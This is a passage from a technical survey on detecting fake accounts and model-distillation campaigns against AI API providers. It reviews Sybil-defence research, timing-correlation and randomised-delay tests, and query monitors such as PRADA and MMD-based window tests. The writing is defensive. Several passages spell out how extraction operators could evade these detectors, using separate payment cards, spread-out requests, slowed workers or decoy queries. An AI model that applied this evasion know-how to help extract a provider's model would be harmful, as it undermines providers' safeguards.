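A company that runs a social network can see the whole graph, so its accounts don't have to investigate one another. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank for such companies. Staff first check a small number of accounts by hand and divide a fixed amount of trust among the real ones, which serve as seeds. In each round, every account then splits its trust equally among its friends. If T(v) is the trust of account v and deg(v) is its number of links,

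new T(v) = Σ T(u) / deg(u),

where the sum runs over all of v's friends u. After about log n rounds, SybilRank stops, divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result.

Dividing both sides of the formula by deg(v) shows that, in each round, an account's new score is the average of its friends' old scores. All the trust starts in the honest region and can reach the fakes only through attack edges, so fakes that are mostly friends with other fakes score low.

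The process has to stop early, because trust keeps spreading across the attack edges until every account has the same score. In a nine-account example from Cao and colleagues, 648 units of trust start on two honest accounts. After four rounds, the four fakes hold only 98 units in total, and every honest account scores higher than every fake. After more than 50 rounds, the scores no longer separate the two groups.

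If the honest region is fast mixing and the attack edges fall at random, the number of fakes that outrank honest accounts is at most on the order of g log n, the same order as SybilLimit's bound.

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million users. Tuenti employed 14 people full time to review accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake. By contrast, when the reviewers checked 2,000 accounts at the very bottom of SybilRank's ranking, all were fake. They then sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000. Almost all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. At this rate, reviewers could find 180,000 fakes in about 570 hours, compared with about 10,300 hours through user reports.

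These results measure precision. Cao and colleagues also estimated how many fakes SybilRank missed, but could not publish the figure for confidentiality reasons. SybilRank certainly missed some, because fakes also appeared above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, where their share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to fakes that had befriended many real users.

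Tuenti also suited the method. New users could join only by invitation, so every fake had at least one link, and the fakes were densely connected to each other. Cao and colleagues excluded very new accounts because real newcomers also have few friends. This is reasonable when spammers build up profiles over time, but it would exempt the short-lived accounts that extraction campaigns seem to use.

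### How well connected honest people are

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods, and found that all four rank accounts by how well connected they are to the trusted starting account. In effect, each method finds the community around that account (a group with many links inside it and few to the outside) and treats all other accounts as untrustworthy. An ordinary community-finding algorithm performed about as well.

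This is a problem because honest people form many communities. A small cut may separate two universities or two language groups, with no attacker involved. Viswanath and colleagues took a simulated network of 512 honest accounts and moved its links step by step until only five links joined two groups. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method ranks a random honest account above a random fake, so guessing scores 50%. As the groups separated, the accuracy of all four methods fell to nearly 50%. Across eight real networks, accuracy was also lower where community structure was stronger, with a correlation of −0.81.

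An attacker can make detection even less accurate by choosing which honest accounts the fakes link to. In a network of 514 graduate students on Facebook, Viswanath and colleagues let the fakes link to accounts close to the trusted account. Accuracy dropped well below 50%, meaning the methods tended to rank fakes as more trustworthy than honest students.

Mohaisen, Yun and Kim reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010) by measuring mixing directly. They calculated how many steps a walk needs, from the worst starting point, to come within a distance of 0.1 of its final distribution, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. The walk needed between 100 and about 400 steps on the large Facebook, YouTube and DBLP networks (DBLP links computer scientists who have written papers together), and 1,500 to 2,500 on LiveJournal, a blogging site.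 Walks from most accounts needed fewer steps than the worst case, but typically still more than the 10 to 15 used in SybilLimit's experiments.

Part of the disagreement arises because Yu and colleagues had removed accounts with few links from their data in the earlier experiments. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to DBLP, the network mixed much faster, but it lost about three quarters of its 614,981 members. A provider could hardly turn away that share of its honest customers to get faster mixing.

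Longer walks would reach the remote honest accounts, but they would also let in more fakes. The number of fakes that SybilLimit accepts per attack edge grows in proportion to the length of the walk, so walks of 100 steps would admit about 100 fakes per edge. Mohaisen and colleagues also found that networks based on real acquaintance, such as those of physicists who write papers together, tended to mix more slowly than networks where people link freely. This is a problem because the methods need both fast mixing and links that strangers struggle to obtain, and graphs with such links tend to have small cuts between groups of honest accounts.

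SybilRank partly addresses the objection about communities. It accepts any number of seeds, so staff can place some in each large community, and trust doesn't have to spread across the few links between communities. At Tuenti, staff had to check only about 100 accounts to do this. In simulations with five loosely connected communities, spreading the seeds made SybilRank more accurate. It doesn't help against an attacker who has many attack edges.

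### How easily fakes make friends

Fake accounts on Renren, a large Chinese social network, had many attack edges, which are links to honest users. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2014), an extended version of a 2011 study, Yang, Wilson and colleagues examined 667,723 fake accounts that Renren had banned. Between 70% and 80% of them had no link to any other fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and more than 9.8 million attack edges, or about 155 per fake. At ten fakes per attack edge, SybilLimit's bound would allow 98 million fakes, about 1,500 times as many as the group contained, so the bound gives no protection here.

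SybilRank would also have trouble detecting these accounts. Each account's score is an average of its friends' scores, so a fake whose friends are all honest scores about as well as an honest account. The methods can work even if fakes don't befriend one another, but only if the fakes have few honest friends.

On Renren, fake accounts could befriend honest users by sending enough requests. Honest users accepted 26% of friend requests from fakes, compared with 79% of those from normal users. At a 26% acceptance rate, a fake needs roughly 600 requests to collect 155 friends. Software for managing fake accounts, including one tool priced at $37, automated the requests and aimed them at popular users, who accept strangers more readily.

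Cao and colleagues cite studies in which socialbots, which are fake accounts run by software, also befriended real users. In one study, Facebook's automated defences caught only 20% of the researchers' fakes, almost all because users had reported them. Cao and colleagues reply that cheap, mass-produced fakes cannot befriend many real people. That may have been true of most fakes on Tuenti, but the Renren figures show that it is not true in general.

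Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), defend a more modest version of the approach. To find which property of a social graph is hardest for an attacker to imitate, they attached an exact copy of a graph, made up of fake accounts, to the original. An attacker can reproduce the normal distribution of friend counts without any attack edges (links between fake and honest accounts). The hardest property to fake was conductance, which is low when a graph can be split into two parts with few links between them relative to the number of links in the smaller part. In a Facebook graph of 63,392 accounts, adding the copy with 8,119 attack edges lowered the estimated conductance from 0.020 to 0.005, which would reveal the attack. With 81,434 attack edges, or about 1.3 per honest account, the estimate returned to 0.020.

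Alvisi and colleagues conclude that researchers were right to build on conductance but wrong to hope that every honest account could correctly judge every other. They propose that each honest account instead draw up a white list of trustworthy accounts in its own part of the graph, where the assumptions are more likely to hold. They would add simpler checks to catch crude attacks such as those on Renren.

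Another response is to look at refused friend requests. Renren adopted a detector from Yang and colleagues that looks for accounts sending many requests, getting many refusals and having friends who don't know one another. A simple version with fixed thresholds caught 98.7% of the fakes in a test set of 1,000 fake and 1,000 normal accounts, and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal ones. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that also uses recipients' responses to friend requests. It ranks a random real user above a random fake more than 90% of the time, even for new accounts that have sent only a few requests.

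*Integro* describes a system that predicts from users' activity which of them are likely to accept friend requests from fakes. It gives those users' links less weight, so that less trust flows through them, and then ranks accounts by a random walk from a known real account. This helps as long as the predictions are better than random. Boshmaf (2016), who worked on the system, reports that its precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. A tenfold gain is possible only where SybilRank's precision was 10% or less. A gain that large must therefore come from parts of the ranking where SybilRank did badly, which is where fakes with many honest friends would appear.

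### Why the guarantees do not carry over to API accounts

API customers do not befriend one another, and a programmer who opens an account has no reason to list the other customers they know. The provider therefore has no trust graph and no attack edges to count. Methods based on refusals cannot be used either, because API customers do not send one another requests that could be refused. Integro also fails, because there are no victims whose links it could discount.

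A provider could try to create a trust graph by requiring an existing customer to vouch for each new one. But customers would have little reason to be careful. A fake friend on a social network sends its victims spam, whereas a fake API account doesn't harm the customer who vouched for it, so some customers would probably sell their recommendations. Honest newcomers who knew no existing customer couldn't sign up.

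Ordinary referral records are easier to obtain but less informative. Yu and colleagues discuss similar records of who introduced whom in peer-to-peer systems. They point out that an honest user can also introduce many others, directly or indirectly, so a large family of accounts is not necessarily fake.

A provider can build a different graph from its own records, linking any two accounts that have used the same payment card, device, network address or referral code. Unlike links in a trust graph, these links show only that accounts have used the same thing. Similar methods have worked elsewhere. Cao and colleagues mention BotGraph, which finds spammers' e-mail accounts through the network addresses of the people who control them. Renren checked for large numbers of accounts created from one address.

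| | Trust graph | Graph of shared cards, devices and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| What creates a link | An honest person's decision to trust someone | Two accounts' use of the same thing |
| What a link suggests | Two people know each other | One operator may control both accounts |
| What the attacker wants | More links to honest accounts | Fewer links between the fakes |
| How an account without links looks | Suspicious | Like an ordinary new customer |

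The last two rows show why SybilLimit's guarantee does not transfer. The guarantee relies on fake accounts needing links that only honest people can give, but in a graph of shared cards and devices, a fake account needs no links. An operator who gives each of 10,000 accounts its own card, device and address creates 10,000 unconnected nodes. No theorem limits how many more they can add, so the only limit is the cost of the cards, devices and addresses.

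Operators who save money by reusing payment cards and network addresses leave links between their accounts. If an operator spreads 1,000 accounts evenly over 20 cards, each card links 50 accounts, and a provider that catches one account can find the other 49 on the same card. If accounts on different cards also share network addresses, those addresses may link all 1,000.

Innocent accounts also form chains, because a university or a mobile network may route thousands of people through one address. Alvisi and colleagues note that filtering by address penalises all of them. Chains of weak links can also merge into one huge cluster. If links were random, a single cluster would begin to include a large share of all accounts once the average account had more than one link. A provider therefore has to give a shared card much more weight than a shared address, and ignore addresses that thousands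 of people use. Even a shared card may only mean that one company pays for several employees.

Shared payment methods helped Anthropic link DeepSeek's accounts, but the operator could easily have removed those links by using separate virtual cards. That would have left Anthropic with the accounts' matching behaviour as evidence. According to Anthropic's February report, Moonshot used several types of account and reached Claude by several routes, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognise the accounts as one operation.

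Published cases probably overstate how useful shared payment methods are for detecting fake accounts. If a provider finds these accounts by looking for shared cards, operators who are careful not to share cards between accounts may never appear in its reports.

Some of the techniques are still useful without the guarantees. A provider could run SybilRank's averaging in reverse, starting from accounts it has already banned and spreading suspicion along shared cards and devices. Human reviewers would get a ranked list, as at Tuenti, and could notice that a suspicious cluster is really a university before anyone closes its accounts. The ranking would again miss any fake account that shares nothing with a known one.

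A provider could also limit what fakes gain without identifying them. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*. SumUp, a voting system, limits the votes that can pass through each link from outside a trusted group, so a thousand fakes behind one link have no more influence than one. The closest equivalent for an API would be a usage limit shared by all accounts on the same payment card. An operator can get round this limit too by buying more cards, whereas SumUp's attacker would have to get more honest people to link to the fakes.

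Operators find it harder to hide what their fake accounts do than to hide the links between them. Most fake accounts on the social network Renren had no friendship links to one another, but many promoted the same spam blogs. Yang and colleagues connected these accounts by comparing what they posted and when. This method doesn't require a trust graph or a shared payment card.

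## Detecting accounts that act together

An operator can give every account its own payment card, device and network address, but the accounts still do the operator's work. Detectors that compare behaviour look for coordination, which here means statistical dependence that independent users would not show. Two accounts are dependent if knowing what one does, and when, helps to predict what the other does.

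Some benign coordination comes from events that affect everyone. Customers sleep at night, try a new model on the day of its release and wait when the servers slow down. A detector has to adjust for these common causes before it measures dependence between accounts, or it will link unrelated customers. The dependence that remains can be positive, when accounts are active at the same moments, or negative, when they take turns.

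Accounts can act alike without sharing an operator, as when students work through the same assignment on the same evening. The activity of accounts that do share an operator may also be statistically independent, for example if a transfer station forwards each customer's request through a randomly chosen account and the customers act independently.

### Detectors built for social networks

*You Are How You Click* (Wang, Konolige and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that links users with similar clickstreams, the sequences of actions they take on a site, and divides the resulting graph into clusters. The system treats a cluster as fake if it contains enough known fake accounts. *Clickstream user behavior models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a later version of this work, reports a test of the method on 16,000 real and fake Renren users. Renren and LinkedIn also tried the prototype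 on their own data and were interested in deploying it, but these trials don't show that it works at full scale.

A fake account can escape this method by browsing like an ordinary user, but that leaves less time for spam. The method would be harder to use on API customers, because programs that call a model don't produce a varied sequence of clicks. They send one request after another, whether the account is fake or legitimate.

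*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) detects a more specific pattern in Facebook "likes". Spammers sell likes to the owners of Pages, and because they control a limited number of accounts, they use the same ones for many Pages. CopyCatch flags a group of at least n users if they have all liked the same m Pages and their likes for each Page fall within one time window, which can differ from Page to Page. In practice, it also tolerates users who miss a few of the Pages.

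This rule limits what a whole group can do. Facebook keeps its settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give the example of n = 20 accounts, m = 5 Pages and a window of one week. Suppose a spammer with 1,000 accounts wants to promote 100 Pages and fills them one after another. All the accounts can like the first four Pages, but at most 19 can like each of the others at once. The total is 5,824 likes, compared with 100,000 without the rule. A better schedule might produce more likes, and finding the best one is an open problem in mathematics.

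Facebook staff examined 22 of the groups that CopyCatch caught and found that all had produced their likes by deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Most of the others consisted of accounts belonging to real people whose browsers had been infected by malicious extensions. Lockstep behaviour is therefore evidence that accounts have a common driver, but it doesn't show that they are fake. Facebook's response is consistent with this, as it removed some of the likes and stopped the accounts from liking Pages for a month.

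SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, built for Facebook and Instagram, extends the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Two actions match if they involve the same object (for example, the same network address or the same Instagram profile) and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is

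similarity = matched actions / (all actions of both accounts − matched actions).

If two accounts each perform ten actions and eight match, they share 8 out of 12 distinct actions, so their similarity is 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs above a threshold, groups linked accounts into clusters and discards clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. It is practical on a network with hundreds of millions of users because it compares only accounts that share an object. Comparing every pair of clickstreams would be impractical at that scale.

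In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security team checked random samples and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts as malicious in each of the five uses they tested. In the three uses where Facebook already had other detectors, those detectors had missed most of the accounts. Some of the accounts SynchroTrap caught ranked in the middle or near the top of SybilRank's list, so it detected accounts from their behaviour that could not be detected from their friendships. As with SybilRank at Tuenti, these figures measure precision, and nobody knows how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

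An attacker can escape detection by spreading actions over more time, addresses or targets. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object undetected, but the limit is too high to matter. If a detection period contains w matching windows, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them, so a week of one-hour windows (w = 168) allows about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. In practice, SynchroTrap works because spammers have few machines and must meet their customers' deadlines. A distiller with thousands of home internet addresses and several months to collect answers has more room to spread out its requests.

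Facebook's Deep Entity Classification, which Xu and colleagues described in 2021, judges each account using a large set of features drawn from the properties and behaviour of its friends and their friends. It trains first on many approximate, automatically generated labels, then on a smaller set of careful human labels. Facebook estimated that the system reduced abusive accounts by 27% beyond what its other methods achieved. An attacker can easily change a fake account's profile but has much less control over the accounts around it, so to evade detection the attacker has to acquire friends that look real. For API accounts, a provider would have to use shared payment cards or devices in place of friendships, and would again miss accounts that share nothing.

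CopyCatch and SynchroTrap both look for accounts that do the same thing at about the same time. Likes and followers are worth more in bulk, so spammers have to repeat the same action across many accounts. A distiller gains little by sending the same question from 50 accounts and would normally divide the questions among them. SynchroTrap could still use a fixed template such as Alibaba's as the shared object. Without one, the accounts may never act on the same object, and the provider has to look for a sign that they are dividing up the work.

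### Accounts that take turns

Khilar's study of dispatchers looks for that sign in the times when each request arrived and when its answer finished. A dispatcher is the code that decides which API key each request uses. A campaign's software typically runs a fixed number of worker processes, each of which sends a request, waits for the complete answer and then sends the next. If a few workers share many keys, only a few keys can be in use at once, because a worker waiting for an answer on one key cannot use another.

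Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio R. Let Xᵢ be the number of requests that key i has in progress at a given moment, and let N be the total for the whole pool. Then

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Var is the variance over time, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. The variance of a total equals the sum of the separate variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs. If the keys are independent, the covariances are zero and R = 1. If the keys take turns, one key's rise tends to cancel another's fall, so the covariances are negative overall and R is below 1. Keys that are busy at the same moments push R above 1.

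Suppose eight workers share 40 keys and choose a key at random for each request. If every worker is always busy, each key has 8/40 = 0.2 requests in progress on average, with a variance of 8 × (1/40) × (39/40) = 0.195. The 40 variances add up to 7.8. The total number of requests in progress is always eight, so its variance is 0 and R = 0. If the keys were independent, the total would have a variance of 7.8 and would often vary between about five and eleven.

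Real workers pause between requests. If each of the 8 workers is busy 80% of the time, the variance of the total is 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28, while the keys' variances add up to about 6.3. R is then about 0.2, still far below the value for independent keys.

Khilar checked this with 703 keys on a live server running a small open model on one graphics processor. The requests came from simulated users, simulated campaigns and a simulated company.

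| Group of keys | R |
|---|---|
| Campaign, random key for each request | 0.10 |
| Campaign, next key on a shared list | 0.12 |
| Legitimate company, random key for each request | 0.10 |
| Relay of independent users, random key | 1.07 |
| Relay of independent users, next key on a shared list | 1.17 |
| 40 ordinary users | 1.11 |

The last three values are within the range that Khilar's classifier treats as chance. A relay's customers do not wait for one another, so the relay does not limit how many requests are in progress, and R therefore cannot detect it.

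If the relay goes through its keys in a fixed order, however, it starts using neighboring keys shortly after one another. Their answers therefore overlap in time, while keys far apart on the list are rarely busy together. Khilar could reconstruct the order of the list by finding which keys overlap. This second test detected the relay in the fifth row of the table, but not the one that chose keys at random.

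A provider can also estimate the number of workers from the timestamps. If a pool starts two requests per second and each worker takes four seconds to receive an answer and send its next request, the pool must have 2 × 4 = 8 workers. In the first two full-scale tests of the classifier, this estimate was within about 0.4 of the true number for nearly every pool whose workers were always busy. A provider could use it to judge whether 40 accounts belong to 40 people or to one small program.

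### Ranking the rest of a campaign

The method is most useful when the provider already knows some of the accounts in a pool, for instance because their questions triggered an alarm. It gives every other key three scores, based on how often the key is busy while the known keys are idle, how often it starts a request just after a known key finishes one, and how often it is busy at the same time as the known keys. To choose between the scores, the method hides each known key in turn and checks which score would have found it.

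Khilar measured the rankings' accuracy by AUC, which Viswanath and colleagues also used for social graphs. Here, AUC is the chance that a random campaign key ranks above a random unrelated one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Starting from 20% of a pool's keys, the method reached an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four kinds of pool among 742 keys. The four kinds were a pool whose dispatcher chose keys at random, one whose dispatcher chose them by task, one whose dispatcher sent every request on two keys and kept the faster answer, and the legitimate company's pool.

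Other pools were harder to detect. Pools that used each key until it reached a limit scored between 0.64 and 0.81, and a pool that followed a shared list scored 0.72. In an earlier run, agents that each kept one key for a whole task scored 0.5. This gap is serious because much of the reported extraction targets agentic work.

Even a ranking with a high AUC does not give a provider a list of accounts it could ban. In one run, the random-key pool had an AUC of 0.97, but when Khilar took as many top-ranked keys as the campaign had, only 72% of them belonged to the campaign. An AUC of 0.97 means that, on average, 3% of unrelated keys rank above a campaign key. That is about 20 keys in a test with 700, but it would be 30,000 at a provider with a million accounts. A large provider would therefore have to narrow the candidates first, for example to accounts opened in the same weeks or using the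 same model.

The method reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.98 on some pools after only ten minutes, while Anthropic's classifiers often take up to two hours to ban an account after it joins a campaign. A provider could use that time to look for the remaining accounts before the operator notices that the first ones are gone.

### Tests on real traffic

Simulated users are probably more regular than real ones, so Khilar also used a public log from Chutes, a platform that serves AI models. The log records when each request started and finished. Khilar developed the method on one hour of traffic and ran the program unchanged on two other hours. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. No known campaigns appear in the log, so Khilar added eleven simulated pools to each hour.

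When given the accounts to examine together, the classifier correctly identified ten of the eleven pools in every hour. Among random groups of real accounts, it wrongly flagged at most one in 200 groups of light users and one to eight in 200 groups of heavier users. Ranking from a 20% seed worked as well as before, with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 for the same four kinds of pool.

Blind search, which looks through all accounts without a seed, failed to find the planted pool in any of the three hours. Blind search is difficult because thousands of unrelated accounts produce many chance correlations, and a real pool has to stand out from them. The observation time needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and falls with the square of the pattern's strength. Real traffic was noisier than expected from the simulations, which made the required time about 2.8 times longer.

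The search did find one real group, 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in the first hour, almost all to the same model. If the requests had gone to these accounts at random, the probability of such even counts would have been about 10⁻³⁰, so a program was almost certainly sending them through the accounts in rotation. Khilar later searched only the heavier users and found a similar group of 56 accounts in another hour's traffic.

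After Khilar adjusted the formula for real traffic, it predicted that blind search would find the group of 46 among 3,014 accounts after 59 minutes, and the search took 60. At a larger provider with 100,000 accounts, finding the same group would take about 33 hours. That might be fast enough to catch a relay that runs for months, but not accounts that an operator replaces every day or two.

Khilar wrote down 68 predictions before the experiments, and 52 held. The failures include both attempts to find the planted pool by blind search in the two final hours, so they affect what a provider can expect from the method. Khilar simulated every campaign that had a known answer, and the largest test population had about 3,000 accounts. The results for ranking and classification are promising, but nobody has published a test on a real extraction campaign.

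Khilar also measured how much throughput an operator would lose by evading all of these detectors. When each key could send only three requests a minute and the operator could run only eight workers, the best evasion kept 55 to 61% of normal throughput. With 40 workers it kept 83 to 87%, and with looser limits on each key it kept nearly all of it. Timing detection is therefore much stronger at a provider that also limits how fast accounts can send requests and how many can be active at once.

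### Tests in which the provider acts at random

All the methods so far compare suspicious accounts with normal traffic, which keeps changing. In one analysis of real chat logs, groups that should have been innocent crossed Khilar's alarm threshold 2.3 times as often as predicted. A provider can avoid this problem by changing something at random and watching which accounts react.

One test for linked accounts is to delay some answers at random. For each request, the provider secretly flips a coin, and on heads it holds back the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the worker waiting for that answer sends its next request on another key, that request starts late too. The provider compares how soon requests start on the other keys after heads and after tails. A consistent difference shows that requests on those keys waited for the delayed answers.

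The comparison is valid because only the coin decides which answers are late. A busy afternoon or a new model may change traffic on all the keys, but its effect cannot differ between heads and tails except by luck. To check how much luck could explain, the provider can reassign the heads and tails thousands of times on a computer and find the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value, and it requires no assumption about how customers normally behave.

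On Khilar's server, campaigns whose workers moved between keys differed from chance by 13 to 18 standard deviations. None of 50 groups of ordinary users had a p-value below 0.01 in either of the two main runs. The simulated company differed from chance by 12.6 and 13.9 standard deviations, about as much as the campaigns. Running the test on everyone would delay answers by about 76 milliseconds on average, so Khilar recommends using it only on suspects. An operator could evade the test by slowing each worker by about a quarter, and could make up the loss with more workers.

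The other test slows a suspected group during randomly chosen periods to see whether its work moves to other accounts. Khilar simulated this in the earlier study of query monitoring, using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In each of twelve weeks, a coin flip decided whether to slow the suspects. Khilar checked whether 50 similar accounts sent more of the relevant questions in the slowed weeks or the weeks after them.

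There are 4,094 possible schedules, excluding the two in which every week or no week is slowed. If the 50 accounts have nothing to do with the suspects, their traffic would have been the same under any schedule, so the provider can compare the effect measured under the real schedule with the effect calculated for each of the others. If only 20 of the 4,094 schedules give an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.5%.

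The test raised one false alarm in 120 runs without a campaign, about the rate expected from a 1% threshold. When the suspected group held only about half of a campaign's accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the group. Campaigns that did not move their work lost 40% of their throughput. But the test also raised an alarm in 82 to 98% of runs when the accounts belonged to an honest team of 20 that shared a queue of work.

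Those alarms can occur even when the randomisation works. It protects accounts that have no connection with the suspects, whereas the team's accounts do pass work to one another. The test correctly detects that connection, but the provider still needs to find out whether the team is distilling the model.

Slowing accounts burdens legitimate users more than delaying a few answers does. At the precision Khilar's detector achieved in large populations, a provider would slow about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. Twelve weeks is also long compared with the reported campaigns, several of which collected millions of answers in under three weeks.

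### Telling campaigns from honest companies

Timing can show that accounts run on the same system, but not what the system is used for. A company that spreads its work over several keys has the same occupancy ratio as an extraction campaign, ranks just as clearly from a seed and reacts in the same way to both randomised tests. More timing data would not help to distinguish them, because they operate in the same way.

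How much this matters depends on how many honest groups share machinery across accounts that the provider has not linked. If a blind search found ten honest groups for every campaign, only one alarm in eleven would be correct. Each hour of the Chutes traffic contained one group of real accounts in rotation among a few thousand active accounts, and nobody outside the platform knows whether those groups were honest. At that rate, a provider with a million active accounts would have several hundred such groups to investigate. The rate is probably lower at a provider that checks its customers' identities.

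Some groups have an obvious innocent explanation. In one of the hours, 16 accounts each sent exactly 273 requests at the same moments, and each account used a different model. Their occupancy ratio was 10.8, so they were active at the same times rather than taking turns. This looks like someone comparing models by giving them all the same questions.

Starting from known distillers avoids part of the problem, because the provider already has evidence of what the seed accounts are for. That evidence does not automatically extend to accounts added because of their timing. Transfer stations also serve ordinary customers, so an account in the pool may never have carried a distillation request. A provider that forbids resale may still have grounds to close such an account, but it could not count all of the account's exchanges as extraction.

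The provider can also ask the owners to explain why their accounts appear connected. An honest team could put its accounts under one bill and accept a combined usage limit. Their shared infrastructure would then no longer be suspicious. A distiller that agreed to these terms would lose the advantages of having many accounts.

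## Detecting extraction from the questions asked

Even extraction accounts that share no payment card, network address or timing pattern have to ask questions useful for training the student model. A model meant to learn mathematics, for example, needs answers to mathematical problems. Researchers have therefore tried to detect extraction from the questions themselves, first within a single account and later across many.

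### Monitors that judge one account at a time

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor for image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as digits or traffic signs. Extraction attacks at the time started with a few real images, then generated artificial ones, each at a controlled distance from an earlier image, to learn as much as possible from every answer.

For each client, PRADA records the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier image in the same class. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), while an attack produces spikes at the distances its software uses. PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which falls as the distances depart from this shape, and raises an alarm when the statistic drops below a set threshold.

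On handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms on simulated honest clients. On traffic signs, it missed one attack completely at a threshold that gave no false alarms. A more sensitive threshold detected that attack but wrongly flagged clients who sent a series of pictures of the same sign, as a self-driving car would.

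An attacker with a single account could hide by adding useless queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten useless queries for every useful one. Splitting the attack over many accounts requires no extra queries, and they acknowledge that enough accounts will defeat PRADA. The test doesn't begin until a client has sent 100 queries, while the average account in Moonshot's ten-day relay of requests to Claude sent about 56.

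Khilar used real chat traffic to measure how splitting a campaign across accounts affects detection. When a campaign used 50 accounts, each about as active as a typical user, monitors that assessed each account separately caught it in at most 1% of weeks.

PRADA also works poorly on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that it flagged 51.6% of honest users' question streams and 49.0% of attackers', which is no better than chance. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA's assumption about distances suits attacks that combine real images with synthesised ones. A distiller who sends ordinary mathematics problems doesn't produce that combination.

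### A theoretical limit on watching questions

Cryptography limits what any monitor of this kind can guarantee. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, studied a learner who discovers an unknown function by asking for its value at chosen points while an observer sees every question and answer. For some functions, including decision trees (models that reach an answer through a series of simple tests), they found a way to learn that reveals nothing about the function, or about what the learner now knows of it, to an observer with realistic computing power.

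The proof assumes that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. The task is to recover a hidden string of bits from many equations about it, some of which are wrong. Cryptographers generally believe that no efficient method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Karchmer later applied the idea to defences that observe queries and decide whom to block. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers before they copy the model. If a strong form of the noise assumption holds, no efficient defence can be both complete and sound for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent.

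The theorem is about small decision trees, so it doesn't apply directly to a frontier language model. It also shows only that some attack succeeds, and that attack may be unlike anything distillers do. But it gives good reason not to expect a general proof that a question monitor works, so a provider has to test the monitor against particular kinds of campaign.

### Testing a whole window of traffic

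If an operator has divided the questions among many accounts, the provider can put them back together. Liu and colleagues test windows of 1,500 questions, which may come from one account, several accounts or the whole service. An encoder, a small language model, first turns each question into a list of numbers called an embedding. Questions on similar topics get similar embeddings. The test then calculates a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

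MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within past traffic − 2 × average similarity between the window and past traffic.

If the window resembles past traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If many questions in the window are about topics that are rare in past traffic, the last average is relatively low and the result rises. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing samples of past traffic with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

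Across fourteen combinations of attacks and honest questions, the test flagged 0.3% of honest windows. It caught every window in which at least 25% of the questions came from an attack, 93.7% of windows when the share was 10%, and 59% when it was 5%. The test needs large windows, because in a smaller comparison with a 10% share, it caught the attack in only 4.8% of windows of 100 questions.

The false-positive rate of 0.3% is per window. A provider that handled 100 million questions a day would have about 67,000 windows and 200 false alarms every day. Each alarm would cover 1,500 questions without showing which accounts were responsible.

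The honest traffic in this experiment was also unusually stable, because Liu and colleagues took the past traffic and the honest test windows from the same dataset. Real users' interests change from week to week, and groups of users often ask about the same thing at once. Khilar ran a test of this kind on real chat traffic, aiming for false alarms in 1% of weekly samples, and got them in 11.6%.

### Comparing groups of accounts with past weeks

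Khilar's own monitor handles these changes better. Each week, it finds the group of accounts whose questions are most unusual when taken together and compares that group with the most unusual groups of past weeks.

1. An encoder turns each question into an embedding. The monitor summarises each account's embeddings in a fingerprint, a set of numbers that are large if the account keeps returning to the same topics and small if its questions are scattered.
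2. From each fingerprint, the monitor subtracts what it would expect from an account that sent the same number of typical questions from the preceding four weeks. It also rescales the result so that popular topics don't stand out.
3. It compares the remaining deviations of every pair of accounts. Independent accounts deviate in unrelated directions, while a campaign's accounts deviate towards the same topics. The strongest shared direction (the top eigenvector of the matrix of comparisons) picks out a suspicious group.
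4. It scores the group. The score is high if the group concentrates on a broad topic without sending many near-identical questions.
5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the threshold is the score that 99% of past weeks stayed below. Khilar found that each past week has to be kept whole. A common statistical shortcut creates artificial weeks by mixing accounts from different periods, but this breaks up groups of students with the same assignment or employees who run the same script. The artificial weeks then have fewer high scores than real ones, so the threshold comes out too low. Thresholds that were never updated also failed, with false alarms in 12% of later weeks.

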